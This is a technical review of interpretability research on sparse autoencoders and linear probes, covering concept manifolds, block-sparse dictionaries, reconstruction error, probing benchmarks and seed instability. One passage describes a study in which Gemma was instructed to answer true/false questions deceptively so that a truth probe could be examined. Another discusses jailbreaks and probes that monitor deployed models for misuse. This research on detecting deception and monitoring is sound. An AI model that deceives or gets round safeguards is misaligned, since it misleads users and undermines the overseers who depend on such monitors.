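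### Readable and used

A probe may also detect something that merely accompanies the concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the example of a probe for parts of speech that relies on how common each word is. Shen and colleagues' reverse test can check for such substitutes if we can name them. They predicted BERT's activations from a list that included grammatical properties and word vectors. Removing the grammatical properties made the prediction worse even though the word vectors were still there, so BERT's activations contain grammatical information beyond the words themselves. Removing the word vectors worsened the prediction more.

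This still doesn't show that BERT uses the grammatical information, which only an intervention can test. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) compares probes with interventions in vision transformers that count objects. In the final layer, probes could accurately read the count from the object tokens, but replacing those tokens' activations with ones from another image did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, replacing the activations did change the answer, although probes could recover little about the count.

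A probe's direction can also mix parts that the model uses with parts that it doesn't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model followed an instruction to answer true/false questions deceptively. They used an SAE to split the activation into latents, then ranked the latents once by how closely their decoder directions matched the probe's weights and once by how strongly the model's answer responded to a small change in each latent. Only about 12 per cent of the top latents in one ranking were also among the top latents in the other.

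Removing 16 latents that ranked high on both lists changed 13 per cent of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27 per cent. Removing equally large groups of latents that ranked high only for the probe changed about 6 per cent, and removing random groups changed 1 per cent. But the probe-only latents affected the probe's score more than the latents on both lists did. In a sample of the answers, nearly all the changes were from "True" to "False", so the edit did not make the model more honest.

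Part of this difference comes from the method, because the shared latents had to rank high for influence on the answer. The gap also shrank when Tiwari and colleagues ranked latents on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, to 12 per cent against 8.5 per cent. The result is still a reason not to infer what a model uses from the geometry of a probe's weights.

Interventions are easier to interpret when they change the output. A network may be able to compute the same answer in several ways, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites cases in which other components compensated for a part that researchers had removed. If removing a concept from one layer has no effect, the model may not use the concept there, or it may have another copy of it.

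## What does a sparse autoencoder do with a concept that is not a single direction?

A sparse autoencoder usually spreads a concept that is not a single direction over several latents, none of which represents the whole concept. Two invented examples show how it can represent such a concept.

### A circle and an axis

Suppose the values of a concept lie on a circle of radius 1, so the value at angle θ has the activation (cos θ, sin θ). Latents can't be negative, so the SAE uses two for each axis, with the directions (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). At 120° the activation is (−0.5, 0.87), which is 0.5 times (−1, 0) plus 0.87 times (0, 1). These four latents rebuild every point on the circle exactly, with at most two active at a time.

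Now suppose only one latent may fire. If n latents point in evenly spaced directions, no point is more than π/n from the nearest one. The best multiple of a direction at an angle φ from the point misses it by sin φ, so the largest error is sin(π/n). That is 0.43 for 7 latents and 0.16 for 20. (Seven latents would be exact if the concept had only seven values, one in each direction, as may be true of the weekdays.)

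The training loss can be lower for the less accurate solution. With four latents, the active values add up to 4/π, or about 1.27, on average. At λ = 0.1 the average loss is therefore 0.127, all of it from the penalty. With 20 latents and one active at a time, the average penalty is 0.100 and the average squared error is 0.008, for a lower total of 0.108. With only 7 latents and one active, the total rises to 0.161. The figures for one active latent assume that the encoder always picks the nearest latent at its best strength, as a Top-K encoder with k = 1 can.

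In the four-latent solution, each latent is a coordinate and doesn't correspond to any particular value of the concept. The latents in the 20-latent solution each correspond to a narrow range of values, but nothing in the dictionary marks them as parts of one concept.

The second example is the food and country toy, where texts about countries lie at −0.5 and 0.5 and all others at −2 and 2. An SAE with one latent for each side of the axis has no latent for "country". But the values of the two latents add up to the distance from zero, so a linear probe on them could detect "country". An SAE may therefore make a concept easier to detect even when it has no latent for that concept.

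Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) worked out when ReLU latents can pick out a concept by firing, in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. Their conditions use the convex hull of a set of points, which is the smallest region without dents that contains them. For a finite set of examples, a single latent can fire on exactly the examples of a concept only if their hull doesn't touch the hull of the remaining examples. Country fails this test because its hull, which runs from −0.5 to 0.5, lies inside the hull of the other examples.

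If a concept's convex hull contains no other examples, several latents can pick out the concept by all firing together. "Country" meets this condition. ReLU(x + 1) fires above −1 and ReLU(1 − x) fires below 1, so both fire together only for countries. "Doesn't mention a country" fails even this condition, because its hull runs from −2 to 2 and contains the countries. This shows only that suitable latents could exist. Training an SAE to reconstruct x doesn't particularly favor thresholds at −1 and 1.

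### Each encoder suits certain shapes

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that the choice of encoder determines which concepts an SAE can find. An encoder computes a score for each latent, then replaces the list of scores with a nearby list from a permitted set. ReLU permits only lists without negative numbers, and Top-K also limits how many entries can be nonzero. These rules shape the region of activation space in which each latent fires.

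| Encoder | Region in which a latent fires | Concepts it suits |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | One side of a flat boundary | Those that a flat boundary separates from all others |
| Top-K | A set of wedges | Those that differ in angle and all have the same number of dimensions |

A top-K sparse autoencoder has trouble with concepts of different sizes because it activates the same number of latents, k, whether a concept takes one latent to represent or thirty.

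Hindupur and colleagues tested both weaknesses on artificial clusters of points, each standing for a concept. In one test, the clusters lay in a plane at different distances from the origin, and no straight line could separate the nearer ones from the rest. They scored each SAE by the F1 of its best latents, which combines the share of a concept's points that a latent fires on with the share of its firings that are correct (1 is perfect). ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs reached 1 on a separable cluster but never exceeded 0.5 on an inseparable one. Top-K SAEs did rather poorly on both kinds of cluster.

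In the other test, five clusters had 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. Top-K SAEs explained 80 per cent of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs adapted by activating more latents for the larger clusters.

Hindupur and colleagues then designed an encoder, SpaDE, to handle both problems. Each latent has a prototype, a point in activation space, and its score depends on the squared distance from the activation to that point. The sparsemax function turns the scores into the nearest list of non-negative numbers that add to 1. If the squared distances to three prototypes are 0.2, 0.5 and 2, and the scaling factor is 1, the latents' values are 0.65, 0.35 and 0. A latent can therefore fire in a region that is closed on all sides, and the number of active latents can vary.

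SpaDE had an F1 of 1 on both the separable and the inseparable cluster. Its single latents were also the best at identifying parts of speech in a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, and ten classes of photograph in the vision model DINOv2. It identified four of those ten classes perfectly.

The concepts in all these tests were mutually exclusive, as Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge. An activation in a language model combines many concepts, and prototypes are poorly suited to that. If an activation contains one of seven weekdays and one of twelve months, a dictionary that adds directions can cover all 84 combinations with 19 directions, while a dictionary of prototypes needs 84 prototypes.

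In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) proved that if two concepts, such as weekday and month, lie in perpendicular subspaces and the prototypes cover their sums well, no prototype can lie close to the weekdays alone, because the month always displaces it. SpaDE explained about 62 per cent of the variance in activations from the language model Llama 3.1 8B, compared with at least 84 per cent for ordinary SAEs.

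### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues start from a model in which an activation is a sum of a few points, each on the manifold of a different concept:

x = Σ mᵢ, summed over the concepts i that are present.

They call this an additive mixture of manifolds. It is close to the sum of small subspaces that Engels and colleagues proposed, with the added condition that each concept's values form a curve or surface within its subspace. If every manifold is a straight ray from the origin, the mixture reduces to linear representation.

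What matters for an SAE is the number of dimensions of the flat subspace around the manifold, k. One number is enough to give a position on a circle, but the circle takes up two dimensions. An SAE captures a manifold if a fixed group of at most k latents rebuilds every point on it with little error. Bhalla and colleagues proved that this happens under three conditions:

- There are k latents whose decoder directions span the subspace.
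- The cosine similarity between any two directions in the dictionary is below 1/(2k − 1) in size, which is 1/3 for a circle and 1/5 for a manifold in three dimensions.
- The SAE's reconstruction error on the manifold is small.

Twenty latents around a circle break the second condition because neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.95. The four-latent solution also breaks it, since opposite directions have a similarity of −1. The theorem allows latents to be negative and assumes an idealised encoder that chooses latents one at a time. The theorem describes what a good dictionary would make possible, which a trained SAE may not achieve.

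An SAE that does not capture a manifold tiles it, which means that different latents cover different parts. Tiling takes two forms.

| Regime | Latents used for the manifold | Active at any one point | Pairs of latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | About k | The whole group | Fire together |
| Shattering | Many more than k | One or a few, each covering its own patch | Exclude each other |
| Dilution | Many more than k | Several, in overlapping groups that change along the manifold | Some fire together, others exclude each other |

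To see when each regime occurs, Bhalla and colleagues built artificial activations from 48 known manifolds, six versions each of eight shapes, including line segments, circles, spheres and Möbius strips. Each activation had 128 numbers and was the sum of points on four manifolds. They trained Top-K SAEs with 512 latents, allowing between 3 and 25 to be active at once. To measure how well an SAE captured a manifold, they kept only the latents whose directions best explained it, about as many as its subspace has dimensions, and calculated how much of the manifold's variance those latents could reconstruct.

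Too few active latents led to shattering, with latents shared among unrelated manifolds, and too many led to dilution. The capture score peaked at about 4 active latents, which is surprisingly low because four manifolds were present, leaving one latent for each, and even a circle needs two. The latents formed the clearest groups at about 8 to 16 active latents, which is easier to explain because four of these manifolds take up about ten dimensions on average.

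The same team then studied nine concepts in Llama 3.1 8B, including temperature, age, colour, weekdays, years and the formality of a text. They trained five types of SAE on the activations at layer 19, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents, and analysed the SAEs that explained more than 85 per cent of the variance. As they added latents to the group for a concept, the variance explained kept rising until the group had many more latents than the concept had dimensions. They concluded from this that real SAEs dilute manifolds.

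Individual latents covered parts of a concept. For the concept of calendar years, most SAEs had some latents that responded to the last digit, and so fired on one year in every ten, and others that carried information about the decade. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary by Goodfire, where much of the team works, gives an example from temperature. A latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" fires at one end of the scale, and one labelled "Extreme heat and its effects on activities and environments" fires at the other. Both labels are reasonable, but neither shows that the latents cover parts of a single scale.

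Bhalla and colleagues found that latents from different SAEs matched poorly when compared one by one. Taken together, however, each SAE's latents represented the points of a single manifold in a very similar way. Different SAEs seem to divide the same shape among their latents in different ways.

The evidence for dilution is weaker in Llama than in the artificial data, where each manifold's contribution is known. The prompts for a concept also differ in other ways. The colour prompts, for example, contain different hex codes, and some of the extra latents may encode the characters in those codes. Still, the pattern held on average across nine concepts and five types of SAE.

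### Recovering a manifold from its latents

If an SAE has tiled a manifold, researchers can try to find the latents that belong together. Engels and colleagues did this by comparing decoder directions. They reasoned that an SAE with only two latents for a circle would have to activate both, which the sparsity penalty discourages, so it should learn many latents with similar directions in the plane of the circle. The simpler of their two grouping methods links every pair of latents whose decoder directions have a cosine similarity above a threshold, and treats each connected set as a group.

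On the circle with 20 latents, each latent links to its neighbours, and the links form a chain around the whole circle. The four-latent solution would form no group, because its directions have similarities of 0 or −1. So this method can find a tiled manifold but may miss one that the SAE has captured.

A plane found this way can also be more robust to a change of layer than one fitted with labels. Engels and colleagues changed the weekday represented in Mistral 7B by editing its layer 8 activations within the SAE's plane. They then measured the model's score for the original answer minus its score for the new one, so a lower result means the edit worked better. The average was −2.01, compared with −2.58 for a plane fitted directly to labelled activations. When they used the same two planes at layer 6, the SAE's plane gave −2.32 and the fitted plane gave 0.03.

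Bhalla and colleagues instead group latents by when they fire. They use the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Let sᵢ be 1 if latent i fires and −1 if it doesn't. The probability of a whole pattern of firing is

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ),

where the first sum runs over pairs of latents. The number hᵢ accounts for how often latent i fires overall, and the coupling Jᵢⱼ for how strongly latents i and j affect each other's chances of firing. With only two latents, h = 0 and J = 0.5, the two are in the same state 73 per cent of the time. With J = −0.5, they are in opposite states 73 per cent of the time.

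Couplings are more informative than correlations because they control for the other latents. Suppose latents for snow and ice both tend to fire with a latent for winter. The snow and ice latents are then correlated, but their coupling can be zero if the winter latent accounts for the whole correlation. The method groups latents with strong positive or negative couplings, since latents that span a manifold fire together and latents that shatter it exclude each other.

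Bhalla and colleagues compared ways of grouping latents, using the three most relevant latents for each of three concepts (colours, weekdays and temperature). Ising couplings clearly separated the three groups, and so did a simpler measure, the probability that one latent fires given that another does. Similarity of decoder directions and correlation of latent values did not separate them. The test covered only nine latents, but it is evidence against relying on decoder directions alone.

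Applied to a whole SAE, the Ising method recovered groups of latents for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found an unexpected group that tracks how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is. Bhalla and colleagues still call such grouping a workaround, because diluted latents have mixed couplings and form less distinct groups.

Concepts that often occur together are also harder to recover. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) used artificial data to measure how much of each concept's variance was recovered by the best-matching latent or group of latents. Single SAE latents recovered 0.36 of the variance. Two methods of grouping latents by their activity raised this to 0.60 and 0.65 when concepts occurred independently, but only to 0.41 and 0.59 when some concepts tended to occur together.

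### Could manifolds use up the dictionary?

An SAE may use latents to tile a common manifold more finely, instead of using them on rarer concepts, if the finer tiling keeps reducing its loss. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) works out when this would happen. In its model, the i-th most common concept occurs with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss on a concept with n latents is proportional to n^−β. An optimal SAE assigns each new latent to the concept where it reduces the total loss most.

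If β is larger than α, the number of concepts the SAE finds grows in proportion to its number of latents, N. If β is smaller, the number of concepts grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so an SAE with 100 times as many latents finds only about 25 times as many concepts. A single manifold can cause this problem. In one simulation, the most common concept was a manifold, every other concept needed one latent, and β was far below α. An SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million concepts.

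Michaud and colleagues then trained SAEs on single artificial manifolds. On hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, whose points are all the same distance from the centre, β was about 0.05 and some SAEs could still make use of additional latents at 10,000. But when the distance varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension, one for each end of each axis, as in the four-latent solution for the circle.

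A likely reason is that a ReLU latent has a fixed threshold. A latent that fires when the activation extends more than 0.95 along its direction covers 18° on either side at a distance of 1 from the origin, covers 62° at a distance of 2, and never fires at 0.5. It therefore can't cover the same narrow range of values at every strength. Top-K compares latents with one another instead of with a fixed threshold, so it may still tile such a manifold. Michaud and colleagues tested ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, but not Top-K.

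Real manifolds probably vary in strength. Engels and colleagues found a weekday circle in GPT-2 whose radius grows with the activation's intensity, so they compare the shape to a cone. Michaud and colleagues consider this variation the strongest argument that manifolds don't use up real dictionaries. They also found few near-identical decoder directions in SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. They found more in an SAE for the vision model InceptionV1, but some of those may be duplicates. They leave the question open because nobody knows the true values of α and β. The dilution in Llama suggests that SAEs do use some latents redundantly, but it doesn't measure what share of the dictionary these take up.

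### Dictionaries built from regions or blocks

Several recent methods replace the single direction with a larger unit. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) uses a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA), which divides activation space into regions. Each region has a centre and a small set of directions along which activations vary around it. Unlike an SAE, an MFA directly describes the local shape. But it treats each activation as coming from one region, with weights that express uncertainty about which one, so it has the same difficulty with combinations of concepts as SpaDE. It explained only about 55 per cent of the variance in Bhalla and colleagues' tests on Llama.

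Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, keep the sum but group the directions into blocks. Their block-sparse featurizer (BSF) rebuilds the activation as

x̂ = Σ z_g D_g,

where D_g holds the few directions in block g and z_g is a short list of coordinates, which may be negative. In two of the three versions, the encoder keeps the k blocks whose coordinate lists have the greatest length and sets the rest to zero. In the remaining version, a penalty and a threshold on the length of each list do this job. Sparsity thus applies to the number of blocks, and each active block can use all its coordinates.

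On the circle, one block with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) has the coordinates (cos θ, sin θ). This vector has length 1 at every angle, so the same block fires for every value. The length measures how strongly the concept is present, and the coordinates give its value. On the country axis, a block with one coordinate has length |x|. This length separates the two classes, but it is smallest for countries, so the encoder may drop the block for them.

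Fel and colleagues compared the methods on artificial sums of lines and manifolds. The table shows the average share of each concept's variance that its matching unit recovered. A reference method, used as an upper limit, scored 0.99.

| Method | Variance recovered |
|---|---|
| BSF, three versions | 0.93–0.97 |
| SMixAE, another dictionary with multi-dimensional units | 0.71 |
| Top-K SAE | 0.53 |
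| MFA | 0.38 |

Adding the MFA's regions instead of averaging them raised its score to 0.88, which supports the explanation that its main problem is with sums. The comparison favours BSFs because the data had exactly the structure they assume.

A real model provides no correct answer to compare with, so Fel and colleagues measured how many bits each method needs to describe an activation to a given accuracy. Blocks save bits in specifying which units are active. Choosing 10 blocks out of 1,000 takes about 78 bits, while choosing 30 separate directions out of 3,000 takes about 239. In the vision model DINOv3, BSFs gave shorter descriptions than SAEs, and blocks of two to four directions did best. Even blocks with room for 16 dimensions used only about three on average.

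Earlier researchers found neurons in InceptionV1 that detect curves at particular orientations, and SAE latents that detect most of the orientations in between. A single BSF block responds to all the orientations, and its coordinates give the angle. This is good evidence that a BSF can represent in one block a concept that an SAE splits across several latents, but it comes from a vision model, and language models may contain a different mix of lines and manifolds.

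Jerpelea and Ananthram independently tested BSFs on 64 straight and 64 curved artificial concepts. The BSF recovered 0.77 of the variance whether or not the concepts tended to occur together, a clear advantage over grouping SAE latents afterwards. But it still split some manifolds between two blocks, and changing the number of blocks or allowing more to be active did not prevent this. Each concept fit into a single block in at least one of ten training runs, so the problem seems to come from training rather than the concept's shape.

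The proposed remedy, Tournament Top-K, goes through the blocks from strongest to weakest and skips any that overlaps too much with one already accepted, so two blocks that share a concept compete for it. The method raised the proportion of well-recovered manifolds from 77 to 90 per cent.

Block size is a harder problem. All the blocks in a BSF have the same number of directions, and Jerpelea and Ananthram saw blocks of three absorb up to three unrelated straight concepts. They tried mixing blocks of one, two and three directions under four different selection rules, but training failed each time, sometimes because the larger blocks were selected too often and sometimes because the smaller ones were. In BSFs trained on DINOv3 and the image–text model CLIP, they found blocks for properties such as colour and position, but most concepts were spread over several blocks, and they had to remove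 many blocks at once to see an effect.

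## How much do sparse autoencoders miss, and is nonlinear encoding the reason?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) typically leave between a tenth and a third of the variance in a language model's activations unexplained. They rarely beat plain linear probes at detecting a known concept, and two SAEs trained on the same data can share fewer than half of their latents. Nonlinear encoding may cause some of these failures, but researchers have reproduced several of them in artificial data where every concept is a direction.

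### Dark matter

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025) studied the reconstruction error, x − x̂, which they call dark matter. Gao and colleagues had found that this error shrinks as SAEs get larger but seems to level off above zero. If missing latents were the only cause, a large enough SAE should remove the error.

To find out what the error consists of, Engels and colleagues fitted a matrix B that predicts it from the original activation, using 150,000 activations, and tested the fit on 97,000 others. This splits the error into two parts:

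linear error = Bx

nonlinear error = (x − x̂) − Bx

A missing linear concept should show up mostly in the first part. If the SAE has no latent for a concept, the error contains the concept's strength times its direction. B can reconstruct that term as long as a weighted sum of x's entries gives the strength.

The table gives each part as a share of the activations' variance. These shares come from the curves fitted to SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 latents active at a time.

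| Latents in the SAE | Total unexplained | Linear part | Nonlinear part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 31.1% | 18.9% | 12.2% |
| 1,048,576 | 21.9% | 9.7% | 12.2% |
| Unlimited (extrapolated) | 18.6% | 6.4% | 12.2% |

With 64 times as many latents, the linear part is about half as large, while the nonlinear part stays the same. In some other layers, the nonlinear part also shrinks a little as SAEs grow.

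An SAE can make nonlinear errors even when the model encodes a concept linearly. Suppose a concept has its own direction and a strength s between 0 and 1, and its latent outputs s when s is above 0.5 and zero otherwise. The error is then s below the threshold and zero above it, which is not a linear function of s. If all strengths are equally common, the best linear prediction from s explains only a fifth of the variance in this error. The SAEs in the table use JumpReLU, which has this kind of threshold.

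Engels and colleagues suspect that the nonlinear part contains few concepts that a larger SAE could learn, and that some of it may consist of nonlinear transformations of linear concepts. They trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 per cent for the linear part, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. Both differences are in the expected direction, but they are small.

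They also replaced the encoder with a slower search that chooses latents from scratch for each activation. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5 per cent but hardly changed the nonlinear part, so the encoder is probably not the main source of the nonlinear part. However, the search used the same dictionary and number of active latents, so it would still have dropped weak concepts. The nonlinear part was smaller in SAEs that allow more active latents, as we would expect if dropped concepts contribute to it.

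The nonlinear part of the error affects the model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues added either part of the error back to the reconstruction, the predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part.

In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) looked for nonlinear combinations more directly, by predicting the error of an SAE for OpenLLaMA-3B from a weighted sum of the SAE's latents and products of pairs of latents. Together these reduced the error by 23 per cent, but the products contributed only 4.5 per cent of the correction, or about 1 per cent of the error. The weighted sum contributed the rest, but the SAE's decoder already computes a weighted sum, and a second one probably helped because Claflin had trained the SAE with 1,024 active latents and then used only the top 250. Claflin regards the products' contribution as evidence that models encode combinations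 of concepts nonlinearly. Even if that is right, pairwise products account for very little of what this SAE missed, although more complicated functions could account for more.

### Sparse autoencoders against plain probes

An SAE can reconstruct activations imperfectly and still be useful. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested the usefulness of SAEs on 113 yes/no classification datasets, with tasks such as recognising front-page headlines and ungrammatical sentences. They expected latents to help most when training data are poor, because a probe that can use only a few meaningful latents should be less likely to fit noise.

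For each dataset, they ran Gemma-2-9B's last-token activations through an SAE and kept the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes. They then trained a linear probe on those latents. The competing methods used the raw activations and included logistic regression, a small neural network and three other standard classifiers.

Anyone who tries enough SAEs will find one that beats other methods on the test data by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore imitated a practitioner choosing from a "quiver" of methods. They picked the method with the best AUC on validation data, and only then measured its AUC on the test data. They did this once with SAE probes in the quiver and once without.

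| Condition | What they varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Nothing; up to 1,024 balanced examples | SAE probe chosen on 14 of 113 datasets, average AUC slightly lower |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful gain on average |
| Imbalance | 5 to 95 per cent positive examples | No meaningful gain on average |
| Label noise | Up to half of the labels flipped | No meaningful gain over logistic regression |
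| Distribution shift | Language, names or style of the test texts, in eight datasets | Often worse than logistic regression |

For label noise and distribution shift, the validation data would have been misleading, so they compared a single SAE probe with logistic regression.

One shifted task was to detect the phrase "living room". The best latent had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 on its French translation, and it did not fire on the French phrase. Its label, "mentions of living rooms", was accurate for English but too broad.

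An earlier Anthropic study found a small advantage for SAE probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues showed how such an advantage can arise. Their own SAE probes beat the baselines on only 2.2 per cent of datasets. When they let the SAE probe use each latent's highest value across all tokens, while the plain probe still used only the last token, the SAE probe won on 19.6 per cent of the 60 datasets they tested. When they let the plain probe combine tokens too, the SAE probe's share of wins fell to 8.7 per cent.

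SAEs helped the researchers find flaws in the datasets. One latent led them to sentences wrongly marked as correct in a well-known grammar dataset. Another fired mainly on punctuation, which led them to discover that, in one dataset, ChatGPT's texts usually ended in a full stop and human texts in a space. Plain logistic regression also revealed both problems, but only after the researchers knew from the SAEs what to look for.

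A commenter on Kantamneni and Engels's post about this work, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, objected that they used the same layer for every task. A concept might have its own latent at a different layer, and a poor choice of layer would hurt a probe limited to a few latents more than a probe on the whole activation. This could explain some of the SAE's losses, but not why giving the plain probe more tokens removed more than half of the SAE's wins.

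### Google DeepMind changes its priorities

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. They used probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts and tested the probes on new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. SAE probes did worse than linear probes, which did surprisingly well. The team gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority for the time being.

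Smith and colleagues had other reasons besides this experiment. They cited other groups' failures in steering models and removing knowledge from them, as well as the shortage of convincing successes. They argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they beat simpler methods.

Marks, who ran the XOR experiments described earlier, objected that probing does not test whether an SAE has found the right concepts. Even a perfect dictionary might not help a classifier generalise, because a probe on the whole activation can already use everything in it. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that a near tie would not have worried him, but that the size of the gap suggested the SAEs lacked the right concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues partly agree with Marks, writing that even the model's true concepts might give a probe only a mild advantage.

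A linear probe on the raw activations detected harmful intent better than the SAE's latents did, so the concept was linearly accessible and nonlinear encoding can't explain why the SAE did worse. Smith and colleagues suggest that the SAE may have failed to learn the concept, or that the model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the probe combines many related ones.

Laboratories now seem to use probes and SAEs for different jobs. Kramár and colleagues reported that Google uses probes to monitor Gemini for cyber misuse. Nanda considers SAEs most promising for discovery and for generating hypotheses. In 2026, Bhalla and colleagues mentioned two such uses, debugging deployed models (citing OpenAI) and finding candidate biomarkers in a model of epigenetic data. In both cases, researchers can use other methods to check what they infer from a latent, so it doesn't matter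 much if the dictionary is incomplete.

### Nearly random dictionaries score well

Researchers usually judge an SAE by how well it rebuilds activations, how well labels predict when its latents activate, how well single latents detect known concepts, and how well edits to latents change one fact without changing others. For example, an edit should make the model continue as if Paris were in Japan while still treating its people as French speakers.

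Korznikov and colleagues asked how SAEs would score if training could not choose their directions freely. They trained three kinds of restricted SAE, mostly on Gemma-2-2B:

- Frozen decoder. The decoder directions keep their random starting values.
- Frozen encoder. The encoder vectors keep their random starting values, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.
- Soft-frozen decoder. Each decoder direction can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.

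In the main comparison, the restricted SAEs scored 0.87 against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs on labels, 0.69 against 0.72 on detecting concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing facts. An SAE with tens of thousands of latents will have some that match almost any concept by chance, so a test that picks the best latent for each concept favors SAEs with more latents.

The soft-frozen SAE's decoder directions can still learn a lot, because a cosine similarity of 0.8 lets each one turn by up to 37° from its random start. At that limit, a direction is 0.8 times its random start plus 0.6 times a perpendicular direction learned in training. When the decoder directions were completely frozen, explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58 and the editing score fell from over 0.7 to about 0.6, so reconstruction and editing do distinguish a trained dictionary from a completely random one. But an SAE can pass all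 four tests with mostly random directions, so high scores are poor evidence that its latents match the model's concepts.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues randomised the language model instead of the SAE. In many settings, SAEs trained on Pythia models with random weights had label and reconstruction scores similar to those of SAEs trained on the real models. A latent can therefore have a good label even if the model has learned nothing about the concept.

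### Different seeds, different latents

If SAEs found a model's true concepts, SAEs trained from different random weights should learn mostly the same latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random seed. They matched the latents of the two SAEs one to one and counted a latent as shared if its encoder vector and decoder direction each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its match. The two SAEs shared 42 per cent of their latents when each had 32,768 latents and was trained on Pythia-160M, but only 30 per cent when each had 131,072 latents and was trained on Llama 3 8B.

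Even with nine SAEs trained for Pythia from different seeds, about 35 per cent of a typical SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight. Some unmatched latents had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1. A single SAE therefore probably misses many interpretable latents that another run would have found.

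Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 to find out which latents do not reappear when training is repeated. About 52 per cent of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about 10 per cent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 per cent. The overlap between runs was higher than in Paulo and Belrose's experiments, which used other models, larger dictionaries and a stricter definition of a match.

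Unstable latents fired less than half as often as stable ones, and more of their labels described fragments of words. Removing them also damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable latents.

The unstable latents differed from run to run, but together they covered much the same subspace each time. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that different seeds often divide the same region of activation space in different ways. Stability was also better than label scores at distinguishing a trained model from a random one. When they repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable latents disappeared, even though labels could still score highly.

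Training SAEs on more data makes them more alike, but the effect levels off. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million activations. In one type of SAE, 2 per cent of latents had a close match in the reference after training on 5 million activations, and 29 per cent did after 50 million. The reconstruction score was already close to the reference's with these smaller amounts of data, so it was a poor indicator of whether the latents differed. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments, the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion activations.

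### Absorption

Absorption occurs when a specific latent activates in place of a general one on some of the inputs the general one should cover. In Paulo and Belrose's example, an SAE has one latent for words that start with "L" and another for the word "lion". When "lion" appears, the general latent may not activate.

The sparsity penalty alone can cause a latent to miss some examples of its concept. Suppose "starts with L" has the direction (1, 0) and "lion" has (0, 1), so that the word "lion" has the activation (1, 1). An SAE with one latent for each direction needs both at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. If the "lion" latent instead has the direction (0.71, 0.71), it can reconstruct the activation by itself at strength 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. The reconstruction is exact in both cases, and the change adds no error elsewhere because the word "lion" always starts with "L". Training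 therefore favors the second version, in which the "L" latent doesn't activate on "lion".

Both concepts in this example are ordinary directions, and a linear probe for "starts with L" would read them easily. The training objective causes the failure, so more data may not fix it. Ghosh and colleagues found that absorption did not consistently fall as the amount of data grew. When latents are used as detectors, an inactive latent is therefore not evidence that its concept is absent.

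Absorption is probably not the main reason SAEs trained from different seeds learn different features. Paulo and Belrose point out that longer training increases absorption but makes the SAEs more alike.

### Is the geometry to blame?

Bhalla and colleagues argue that curved concepts explain three known problems with SAEs. Latents can divide a concept's manifold in many equally good ways, so training with different seeds produces different divisions. Steering with one latent is brittle because the latent covers only part of the manifold, and pushing along its direction moves the activation off the manifold. The labels of individual latents are odd because each latent shows only a fragment of the concept, and the meaning becomes clear only from the whole group.

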